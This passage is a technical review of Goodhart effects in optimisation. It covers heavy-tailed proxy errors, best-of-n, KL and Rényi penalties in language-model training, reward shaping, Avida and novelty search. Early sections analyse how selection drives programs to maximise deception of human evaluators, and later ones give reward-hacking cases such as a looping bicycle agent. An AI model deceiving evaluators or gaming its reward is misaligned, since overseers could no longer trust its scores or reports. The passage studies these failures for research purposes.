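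Utility to humans follows fitness only in a limited sense. Let μ(f) be the average utility of programs with fitness f, and let f* be the highest reachable fitness. If μ is continuous over all reachable fitness values, expected utility converges to μ(f*), which need not be the highest utility available. For example, if utility peaks at a fitness of 8 and then falls, fitness and utility may be positively correlated across most programs, but selection still moves the population past that peak. Convergence to μ(f*) is not guaranteed if a single program could cause unlimited harm, because even a tiny share of such programs could then dominate expected utility.

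Harris also considers programs whose fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and from deceiving human evaluators. Programs pass on the two qualities independently. Under the same locking and upper-limit conditions, selection maximises both. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 2, a population with an average fitness of 11.9 must average at least 1.9 from deception. Deception therefore approaches its maximum even though it contributes much less than capability.

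This result depends on programs being able to become more deceptive without losing capability. If deception took resources away from useful work, selection would still maximise total fitness, but the fittest programs might deceive very little. Harris suggests judging programs by automated, objective criteria, which would remove the reward for deceiving people but still let programs exploit flaws in the criteria.

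## What happens to the intended trait under very strong selection

In the normal model of best-of-n selection, drawing more candidates always raised the expected target value, though ever more slowly. With other kinds of scoring error, the improvement can stop or go into reverse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this by splitting the proxy into two parts:

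proxy score = target value + error

They raise a threshold on the proxy score and follow the target values of the candidates that still pass. Most of their theorems assume that the error is independent of the target, so good and bad candidates are equally likely to have an error of any given size.

### The tail of the error

A candidate can get a very high score by being very good or by having a very large error. Which is more common depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values of quality and of error become rare.

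Extreme values become rare very quickly in a normal distribution, so a very high score usually combines a high target value with a large error. Suppose the score is the sum of the target value and the error, and both are normal with zero average and equal spread. A candidate that scores 10 then has an expected target value of 5, and one that scores 20 has an expected target value of 10.

Power-law errors behave differently. Suppose target values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every error is at least 0.1, and an error exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)⁴. Before selection, the proxy looks excellent because its correlation with the target is 0.987.

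| Proxy threshold | Share of candidates that pass | Their average target value |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 3.3% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 in 34,000 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 1 in 120 million | 0.53 |
| 101 | 1 in a trillion | 0.50 |

A perfect candidate needs an error of at least 1 to pass a threshold of 2, while a worthless one needs an error of at least 2, which is 16 times rarer than an error of at least 1. At a threshold of 101, they need errors of at least 100 and 101 respectively, which are almost equally common, so passing gives almost no information about the candidate's quality.

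Exponential errors fall between these cases. If the average error is 0.1, a perfect candidate is about 22,000 times as likely as a worthless one to pass any threshold above 1. The average target value therefore reaches 0.90 among the top 10 per cent and stays there as selection gets stricter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors. If the proxy's correlation with the target is ρ, the share of candidates kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), which is almost half when ρ is 0.9. The rule is too cautious for the example above, where it gives a limit of 16 per cent although the average target value improves until only about the top 5 per cent are kept.

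The effect of very strong selection depends on how the tail of the proxy's error compares with the tail of the intended trait. If excellent candidates are more common than huge errors, the highest scores go to excellent candidates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the trait's expected value returns to its unselected average for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, provided that the trait's own tail is sufficiently lighter. If the error's tail is light enough and the trait has no upper limit, the trait's expected value rises without limit.

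If the proxy's error is independent of the intended trait, selecting candidates that score above a threshold is on average no worse than choosing at random, however heavy the error's tail. A better candidate can pass any given threshold with a smaller error, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one.

### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify the outcomes by the correlation between proxy and target among the selected candidates. They call the effect weak if this correlation falls to about zero and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, put more emphasis on the target value itself:

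| Effect | What happens as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|
| None | The correlation stays positive and the expected target value approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the expected target value still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected target value stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected target value falls to its minimum |

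Independent normal errors produce the benign effect. When the target and the error have equal spreads, the correlation between score and target is 0.71 among all candidates, 0.30 in the top 1 per cent and 0.18 in the top one in a million. It falls because the selected candidates' scores vary little. Across the same three groups, the average target value rises from 0 to 1.9 and then 3.5 standard deviations, so a falling correlation is not enough reason to stop selecting.

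The power-law example is strong by the 2024 definition, because the correlation among the selected candidates becomes negative, but weak by the 2025 one, because the average target value falls back to 0.50 instead of to zero. When a power-law error exceeds x, the average excess is proportional to x, here a third of it. At a threshold of 11, worthless candidates therefore overshoot by about 3.7 on average and perfect ones by about 3.3, so the worthless ones have higher average scores.

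The strong effect can also require extreme selection before it appears. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, both target and error follow power laws, the error's tail is heavier, and the initial correlation between proxy and target is above 0.9999. The effect appears only when selection narrows to about the top one in 4 million.

### Errors that depend on the target

Real scoring errors are rarely independent of the target. A reward model may overrate long answers, for instance, and long answers may be worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore drop the independence assumption. If target and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected target value above a high threshold m is approximately:

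m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The effect is provably benign whenever the target varies more than the error. Otherwise it can be strong. For example, if the target has variance a = 1, the error has variance b = 4 and their covariance is c = −1.5, the expected target value at threshold m is about −m/4, so it falls as the threshold rises. But here the proxy and target are negatively correlated from the start, and a designer who measured the correlation on ordinary candidates would notice.

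That check is less useful outside the jointly normal case. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the target is a standard normal variable. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the target lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every target value and has a light tail, but almost every candidate with a score above 10 is a mediocre one with a large error. The expected target value approaches 1 and goes no higher. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but even within the mediocre range, better candidates need smaller errors.)

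In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mainly where the target value is close to its minimum of zero. The target value averages 1 before selection. If the smallest error is 1 and the error density falls as 1/x³, the average target value among candidates scoring above 100 is about 0.0001. With a lighter tail of 1/x⁴, it is about 0.000001. The lighter tail gives a worse result because of how the example ties errors to targets, so the example does not show that lighter tails are generally more dangerous.

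El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a still worse case, in which the expected target value falls without limit as selection strengthens. The error has the same average and variance at every target value, but its tail is heavier for worse candidates, so very strong selection favours them.

### Training with a penalty on divergence

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually limit how far it can move from the *base model* they started with. They maximise:

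average proxy reward − β × D

D is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two models. If the trained model produces output y with probability P(y) and the base model with probability Q(y), then:

D = sum over all outputs of P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two models behave identically. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the base model.

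Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty cannot guarantee good results if the base model's proxy rewards have a heavy tail. Suppose its rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³. Training could raise the average reward by 10 or more by making rewards above 1,000 appear once in 100 outputs, or rewards above a million once in 100,000. The table gives the divergence each change would cause, and the corresponding divergence for a light tail, where rewards exceed t with probability e⁻ᵗ.

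| Change | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail | Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards above 1,000, once in 100 outputs | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Rewards above 1,000,000, once in 100,000 outputs | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

With a heavy tail, the more extreme change incurs almost no penalty. If those extreme rewards are errors, the other 99,999 outputs are as good as before and the average true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though in their theorem the trained model merely fails to improve on the base model. If true reward and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the average true reward without limit.

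The theorem shows that such models exist, but training would still have to find them. In the table's second row, the base model produces the extreme outputs once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, both small by current standards. One of them gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts from a chat model. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. This is evidence against a heavy tail, but it covers only a tiny part of the possible texts. Earlier experiments had found that true reward can fall even without a heavy tail, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on the true reward.

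In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can determine the error's tail in advance, because that would require a formula for the true goal. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on optimisation, and that without such a limit the strong effect is a plausible default. They are right about the tail, since samples from an unoptimised model contain few extreme errors. Their claim about the default is less secure, because the theorems they cite cover particular families of distributions. Developers who can measure the target on even a few selected outputs can also detect a decline in it without knowing the tail.

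A different penalty can discourage extreme changes. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use *Rényi divergence*, which gives more weight to outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor. Its order-2 version is the logarithm of the sum of P(y)²/Q(y). In the table, this value rises for the more extreme change. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the average proxy reward for a family of heavy tails somewhat lighter than power laws, though this does not guarantee a better true reward. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy reward closer to a separate "gold" reward than the KL penalty did.

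Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use "tail" differently. Their proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a "heavy tail" means that many answers score close to 1. They find that best-of-n works well when top scores are rare, and that more cautious selection works better when they are common. Their method estimates the tail for each prompt and adjusts the selection accordingly, and it did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. But it measures the distribution of scores, so it would treat two proxies with the same scores alike even if their errors were very different.

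### Five outputs and two proxies

Wahi gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model produces one of five outputs, and two proxies score them:

| Output | Probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

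Proxy A badly overrates d and e, which together make up 4 per cent of outputs. Proxy B badly overrates a, the most common output. Best-of-n returns a given output if all n draws score no higher than it and at least one draw equals it. Under proxy A, for example, it returns c with probability 0.96ⁿ − 0.80ⁿ, because 96 per cent of outputs score no higher than c and 80 per cent score lower. Doing this for every output gives the expected rewards:

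| Draws | Score on A | True reward under A | Score on B | True reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | below 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | below 0.001 |

Under proxy A, the true reward peaks at eight draws, and from 87 draws onwards it is lower than that of a single blind draw. Under proxy B, the true reward falls from the start. The proxy score rises in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

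Measuring the correlation on ordinary outputs would reveal the problem with proxy B, where it is −0.43. It would miss the problem with proxy A, where it is 0.93, because d and e are too rare to affect it much. In a finite set like this, unlimited selection always ends at the output with the highest proxy score, whatever its true reward, so tails do not decide the final outcome.

Staying close to the base model doesn't help with proxy B either. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of at most 0.19 nats from the base model, yet it reduces the true reward by 42 per cent.

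Wahi also tests two other ways of optimising the same scores. The first can shift probability freely among the five outputs. Under proxy A, its true reward rises to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. The second, a rough stand-in for changing a prompt, can shift probability only along one fixed pattern and by a limited amount. Its true reward ends at 0.60 under proxy A, because it cannot put all the probability on e. Under proxy B it ends at 0.04, so a restricted method is safer only if its restrictions keep it away from the proxy's errors.

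### Sampling and local search on the same proxy

The tail theorems treat optimisation as drawing candidates and keeping those with high scores. Training and evolutionary search instead improve candidates step by step, which can lead to different errors. For example, human approval may be a good final check on rocket designs drawn at random but a poor one on designs that a search has adjusted to win approval.

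Researchers at a workshop tested this with small neural networks:

1. They trained a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons on 1,023 random data points, and treated its output as the true value.
2. They trained a second network of the same shape on the true values of 50 random points. This was the proxy.
3. They drew a million random points, and then moved each one uphill on the proxy for 50 steps.
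4. They compared the true values of random and moved points that had nearly the same proxy score.

On average over ten repetitions, the moved points usually had lower true values than random points with the same proxy score. The researchers then trained the proxy to match the slope of the true function at the 50 points instead of its value, and the moved points did better than the random ones.

Local search follows a proxy's slopes, so inaccurate slopes can mislead it badly even when the proxy's values are accurate. The experiment is small and informal, and it does not show which method finds the better candidate with the same amount of computing. It compares points with equal scores, so it leaves out local search's main advantage of reaching high scores quickly.

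Neither blind sampling nor hill climbing is always safer. Suppose a flaw in the proxy gives the highest score to one bad design in a million, and hill climbing reaches that design from a tenth of starting points. A thousand blind draws would include it only about 0.1 per cent of the time, so hill climbing is riskier. But if the bad design is isolated and nearly all slopes lead to good designs, hill climbing will almost always miss it, while a million blind draws would include it 63 per cent of the time.

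### Very capable optimisers

A sufficiently capable optimiser can find even isolated flaws in a proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment and always chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. This reward depends only on outcomes.

They compare an agent that maximises an unrelated reward with an *uninformed policy*, one chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with an untrained control network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot with the wrong goal could do far more damage. Suppose 90 per cent of random policies lead to safe outcomes, but only 1 per cent of the outcomes that a capable agent can reach are safe. The agent is then safe 1 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent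 for a random policy.

A proxy that contains enough information about the true reward would prevent this. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of bits it needs:

bits ≥ d / a

Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent can bring about any single outcome, and d is the KL divergence, in bits, between two weighted coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the lowest acceptable average true reward. The second coin's is the average true reward from maximising the best uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation.

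If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, d is about 2.3 bits. The proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits if a is one in a million, and 2.3 billion if a is one in a billion. A designer who answers yes-or-no questions supplies at most one bit per answer, so supplying 2.3 million bits may be feasible, but supplying 2.3 billion would be very difficult.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, partly because describing a single outcome might take terabytes. But by their formula, the information needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of the full description. If one in 100 is safe, 6.6 bits are enough on average. Terabytes would be needed only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

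The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether another is. An extended version groups outcomes that share the same reward but still assumes that the groups' rewards are independent, although designers often know more about how rewards are related. If the agent can reach some group of outcomes in every environment, such as those in which it stays switched off, then a is 1 and the bound falls to 2.3 bits.

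Their other main result is that limiting the agent can make a poor proxy useful again. They start from the best uninformed policies and penalise divergence from them. If those starting policies sometimes differ in true reward, then however few bits the proxy may contain, some proxy and some strength of optimisation together beat every uninformed policy on average. This follows from Price's selection term, because under very weak optimisation the gain is proportional to the covariance between proxy reward and true reward among the starting policies, so a proxy with positive covariance helps. The theorem does not establish how large the gain is, or that it holds for the proxy a designer has.

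### Proxies that are almost right

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a proxy that agrees with human values almost everywhere can still lead to the worst outcome. In their first example, an AI system controls two railway switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 means a crash. A proxy that agrees on the first three but scores the crash 1 is wrong about only one setting, yet unlimited optimisation leads to the crash. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, and one wrong score is still enough to cause the worst outcome.

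They prove a similar result for a continuous world in which people's ratings run from 0 to 1. Even if a designer requires the proxy to be within a chosen tolerance of the human ratings on all but an arbitrarily small share of states, some proxy will meet the requirement and still give its highest score to the worst state. Roughly, the proof constructs this proxy by adding a narrow spike to the human ratings at that state. Sienicki and Sienicki's guarantee avoids this problem because it limits the error for every candidate.

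Cross and colleagues stress that they prove such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Their theorem also describes what happens as optimisation increases without limit, whereas best-of-n with a modest n would almost always miss a spike that covers a millionth of the space. They point to *quantilizers*, which choose at random from a top share of candidates instead of taking the best one. Choosing from the top 1 per cent would select a spike of that size on average once in 10,000 attempts.

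In the third model, the proxy includes the same attributes that people value but weights them differently. A restaurant's AI system, for instance, may be designed to increase both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but with too much weight on the number of meals. The damage depends on which combinations are possible. Suppose people value satisfaction twice as much as meals, and the proxy's weights are reversed. If each extra unit of one means losing exactly one unit of the other, optimising the proxy eliminates satisfaction and achieves half of the best possible value for people. If the possible combinations form a quarter circle, so that giving up the last of either attribute gains very little of the other, optimising the proxy produces a compromise. The result is about 89 per cent of the greatest possible number of meals and 45 per cent of the greatest possible satisfaction.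 People value this combination at 80 per cent of the best possible outcome.

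## Rewarding intermediate steps when the goal itself gives no guidance

Even a perfect measure of the intended property can make a poor fitness function. If nearly every candidate scores zero, the scores give almost no basis for selecting among them, and selecting on a proxy that rewards partial progress may reach the target much sooner. Animal trainers face the same problem, and in *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. An owner who waits for the dog to complete the whole task may never give it a treat, so a trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up.

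Hill climbing needed about 1.11 million evaluations to find a bit string of twenty ones when only the complete string scored. It needs only about 300 if the string is divided into four blocks of five bits and each block of all ones earns one point. The search still moves at random within an unfinished block, but each block has only 32 possible patterns, and the search rejects any flip that would spoil a completed block.

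### Simpler functions in Avida

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested intermediate rewards in Avida, a simulated world of small computer programs that copy themselves and compete for processing time. Each program's genome is a sequence of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and copying sometimes introduces errors. Every population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could only reproduce. Programs that performed logic functions on 32-bit strings earned extra processing time and so reproduced faster.

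The hardest function was EQU ("equals"), which outputs a 1 wherever its two inputs agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs a 0 only where both inputs are 1, and EQU takes at least five NAND operations. The shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions. A program that got 31 of the 32 output bits right received no reward.

Under the full reward scheme, the two simplest functions each doubled a program's processing time. Three further pairs multiplied it by 4, 8 and 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The team compared this scheme with others that left out some or all of the simpler functions:

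| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, even though they explored more genotypes than those under the full scheme, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million. They explored more because their genomes tended to stay smaller and they reproduced faster. Fifty failures do not prove that EQU was impossible for them to evolve, since a true success rate of 6 per cent would produce no successes about one time in twenty. But the difference between 46 per cent success under the full scheme and zero is much too large to be chance.

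The middle row covers 36 schemes with ten populations each, and EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, so no single simple function or pair of them was necessary. A designer may therefore not need to know exactly which steps lead to the target, as long as the rewards cover enough of them. Leaving some out may still have made EQU less likely to evolve, though the drop from 46 to 34 per cent could also be chance.

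One lineage shows how the simpler functions helped. The first program in it to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 were also needed for simpler functions, so selection already favoured keeping them. The mutation just before EQU appeared knocked out NAND and more than halved the program's fitness, but EQU disappeared when Lenski and colleagues reversed it.

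The reward for EQU itself also mattered. The simpler rewards brought populations within a mutation or two of EQU, but in 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that produced EQU damaged other abilities. Without a reward for EQU, that mutation would have been harmful and selection would have eliminated it. In the lineage above, it destroyed the AND function, which reduced the organism's reward by a factor of 4, but EQU increased the reward by a factor of 32.

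Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they biased the experiment by choosing a target that could be built from useful parts. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such a target. A designer using this method has to set up the same advantage deliberately, which requires knowing enough about the target to choose rewards whose by-products will be useful later.

### When a sparse reward is enough

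A reward for complete success works much better if the learner already succeeds sometimes. *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a video-generating model to solve mazes. The model receives a picture of a maze and generates a video of an object moving from start to goal. Software tracks the object and compares its path with the best one. The sparse reward is 1 if every step matches and 0 otherwise. The dense reward is the share of the path completed before the first mistake, so a ten-step path that goes wrong at step seven earns 0.6.

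| Training on regular mazes | Exactly correct paths | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 33.3% | 76.4% |
| Then a vision-language model as judge | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| Then the sparse reward | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Then the sparse and dense rewards | 61.1% | 75.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without supervised examples | 0.0% | 2.8% |

Liu and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that sparse rewards provide too little signal. The sparse reward alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 72 mazes, in which case the dense reward's advantage would be two mazes. The dense reward measures how much of each path the model completes before its first mistake, yet the model trained on the sparse reward did slightly better on this measure (79.3 per cent against 78.6).

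The training method suggests why. It generates eight videos of the same maze and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the model learns nothing when all eight score zero. That happens in only about 4 per cent of groups if each video has a one-in-three chance of being correct, but in 99 per cent if the chance is one in a thousand. Real mazes differ in difficulty, so the hard ones would still give little signal. Without supervised examples, the model never learned to produce a correct path. At first it followed the right path for only about 7 per cent of its length, so even partial credit was scarce.

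The judge was a worse proxy than either. It gave high scores to videos in which the object moved smoothly and purposefully along wrong paths, and training on those scores cut the model's correct solutions to a third of their original number.

### Extra rewards that create loops

An agent can also learn to collect the intermediate rewards instead of pursuing the goal. Parr describes a soccer robot that gets a reward for scoring and a smaller one for reaching the ball. If it can reach the ball repeatedly, the small rewards may add up to more than a goal is worth. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained a simulated bicycle rider. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

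Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a bicycle moving along four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. The reward is −1 for each move between positions and 100 for the final move into the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every rightward move between positions. A move to the right now gives 2 and a move to the left still gives −1, so each round trip adds 1 to the total. The bicycle can therefore always increase its total reward by making another round trip before entering the goal.

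The repair is to charge for moving away exactly what the bicycle earned for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give the general form. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds this extra reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one.

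To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards along any route s₀, s₁, …, s_T, with discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so everything cancels except γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). On a route that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. On a route that ends, the designer can make the first term zero by setting the potential of every end state to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

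The bicycle example has no discounting. Suppose the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has potential 9, which is harmless because there is only one way to finish. A move to the right between positions still earns 2, but a move to the left now loses 4, so going back and forth loses 2, the same as with no extra reward. A bicycle that reaches the goal collects 9 in extra rewards whether it rides straight there or turns back along the way.

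Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that an extra reward of any other form can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who uses such a reward therefore needs to know something about the environment that rules this out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to all changes to a reward that preserve the best policies. The Avida rewards did not have the potential form, but each function earned its reward only once in a program's lifetime, so programs could not gain more by repeating it. The highest possible reward also required all nine functions, including EQU.

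The ideal potential of a state is the highest total the agent can still earn from there. For the bicycle, before any extra reward, these totals are 97, 98, 99 and 100 for the four positions, and 0 for the goal. With these as potentials, every correct move earns 0 and every move to the left earns −2, so the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these totals would already have solved the problem, but a rough estimate can also help. In one of Ng and colleagues' test problems, an agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. With each flag, their potential rose by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole task. If the task takes about 100 steps, each flag is worth 20, so collecting a flag is rewarded much as performing a simpler function is in Avida.

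Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning methods, adding these rewards has the same effect as starting the learner with higher estimates for states of high potential. The rewards act as an initial hint, which experience can later correct. A bad hint can still slow learning, because the theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, not that the learner will find it. If the best policy under the original reward is a bad one, it also remains the best after the rewards are added.

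### Rewards that count surviving genes

Another way to get frequent feedback is to build the reward out of the goal itself. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, wanted simulated creatures that are good at passing on their genes. Their reward gives feedback on this at every time step, whereas natural selection gives it only through births and deaths. The reward is a count of all living creatures, each weighted by the share of genes it has in common with the learner. A creature whose only living relatives are two offspring with half its genes gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. At death it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that live on, with later copies discounted.

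The creatures lived in a grid world where they could gather food, attack each other and reproduce. In the version with asexual reproduction, they first learned to survive and to attack every creature they met. Later they began to reproduce, and attacks within families rose until they learned to recognise their kin. Finally, old creatures that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take their food. The average lifespan fell but the population grew, so a reward for individual survival would have discouraged this behaviour.

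Abrantes and colleagues compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that scores only whole lifetimes. Creatures using their method formed larger populations and lived longer than those using CMA-ES. When they put two families from each method into the same world, the CMA-ES families consistently died out quickly. The comparison does not show how much the reward contributed, because the two methods also learn differently and CMA-ES was not designed for worlds where competitors are learning too.

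Abrantes and colleagues say that their reward is always aligned with fitness but not guaranteed to be optimally aligned. They call a reward optimal if it leads to the highest fitness after learning, which depends on both the behaviour it favours and how easily an agent can learn from it. In some experiments, they used a denser version of the reward to speed up training. The approach requires a complete count of gene copies, which is available only in a simulation.

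### Novelty search

All of these methods depend on the designer knowing what progress looks like. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried doing without that knowledge. They evolved neural networks to steer a robot through a maze, and scored them in one of three ways. The fitness score rewarded a robot for finishing close to the exit, measured in a straight line. The novelty score rewarded it for finishing far from where other robots had finished, measured as the average distance to the nearest end points in the current population and an archive of earlier ones. The third score was random. The algorithm was otherwise the same, and each run could test up to 250,000 networks.

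| Maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and fitness-based search about 56,000. The hard maze has dead ends close to the exit, and the only way through first leads away from it. As with the deceptive traps on bit strings, the fitness score led the search to the wrong place, and fitness-based search did no better than random search. Novelty search gave robots little reward for finishing in a dead end where others had already finished.

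Lehman and Stanley also evolved two-legged walking robots, with 50 runs of novelty search and 50 runs that selected for distance. Novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for robots selected for distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best one selected for distance walked 6.8 metres. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically but soon falls over scores badly on distance, although it may be closer to walking than one that lunges forward. Novelty search keeps the robot that swings its legs if it falls in an unusual way.

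*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues from such results that objectives themselves can mislead a search. As a general rule, it says, the more ambitious an objective is, the less information its gradient provides. It gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together to get free.

The maze results support a narrower claim than the rule about ambitious objectives. Straight-line distance to the exit is only a proxy for reaching it. Scoring distance along the corridors instead would not lead the search into dead ends, though the designer would need to know the route to write that score. The experiment therefore compares two proxies, one of which was badly chosen for this maze. A few tasks chosen for being deceptive cannot establish the general rule, though it may well hold for many problems.

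Novelty search also relies on the designer's knowledge. It made sense to compare robots by where they finished because the exit is a place. When Lehman and Stanley compared them only by their distance from the exit, so that robots in opposite corners could count as alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. The outer walls also mattered, because inside a closed maze a robot soon has to learn to get past obstacles to finish somewhere new. With two walls removed, robots could keep finding new places in the empty space outside, and novelty search did not do significantly better than fitness-based search.

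Novelty search also does not tend to improve a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining its best results with an ordinary objective, or rewarding novelty and fitness together.

### A smoothed score that beat the exact one

Some objectives give guidance but are full of small dead ends, and an approximation may then work better. Yackley and Lane (2012), in *Smoothness and Structure Learning by Proxy*, found this when searching for *Bayesian networks*, diagrams whose arrows show which variables in a data set depend on which. An exact score measures how well a diagram explains the data, but calculating it requires going through the whole data set. Yackley and Lane calculated it for 25 to 250 random diagrams and fitted a smooth function to the results. They then ran the same greedy search, which adds or removes one arrow at a time, on the exact score and the smooth function.

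They judged the final diagrams by the exact score in both cases. Higher, meaning less negative, is better:

| Data set | Variables | Exact search | Proxy search | Exact time | Proxy time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult1 | 15 | −1.219 | −1.265 | 91 s | 23 s |
| Adult2 | 15 | −3.059 | −2.964 | 150 s | 35 s |
| Adult3 | 15 | −4.879 | −4.679 | 210 s | 18 s |
| Census-Income | 42 | −8.205 | −9.614 | 733 s | 501 s |
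| TIC2000 | 86 | −3.498 | −3.050 | 45 s | 23 s |
| Musk | 168 | −7.659 | −5.579 | 3,907 s | 667 s |

(Scores are in units of 100,000.)

On the Musk data, the exact search stopped at a diagram that no single change could improve, while the smooth function let the search continue past such points. The proxy's values were often far from the exact ones, but it usually ranked neighbouring diagrams correctly, which was what mattered. An earlier proxy by the same group had accurate values but got most differences between neighbours wrong, and it was useless for search. In the neural network experiment with random and moved points, accurate slopes also mattered more than accurate values.

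On the Musk data, the proxy's results improved up to 60 training diagrams and then got worse, probably because the function began to reproduce the small dead ends it had previously smoothed away. The comparison therefore somewhat favours the proxy, since Yackley and Lane report the number of training diagrams that worked best for each data set, and the Musk result comes from a single run. They also did not restart the exact search from other diagrams, a common way to escape dead ends, though each restart would have added to its running time.

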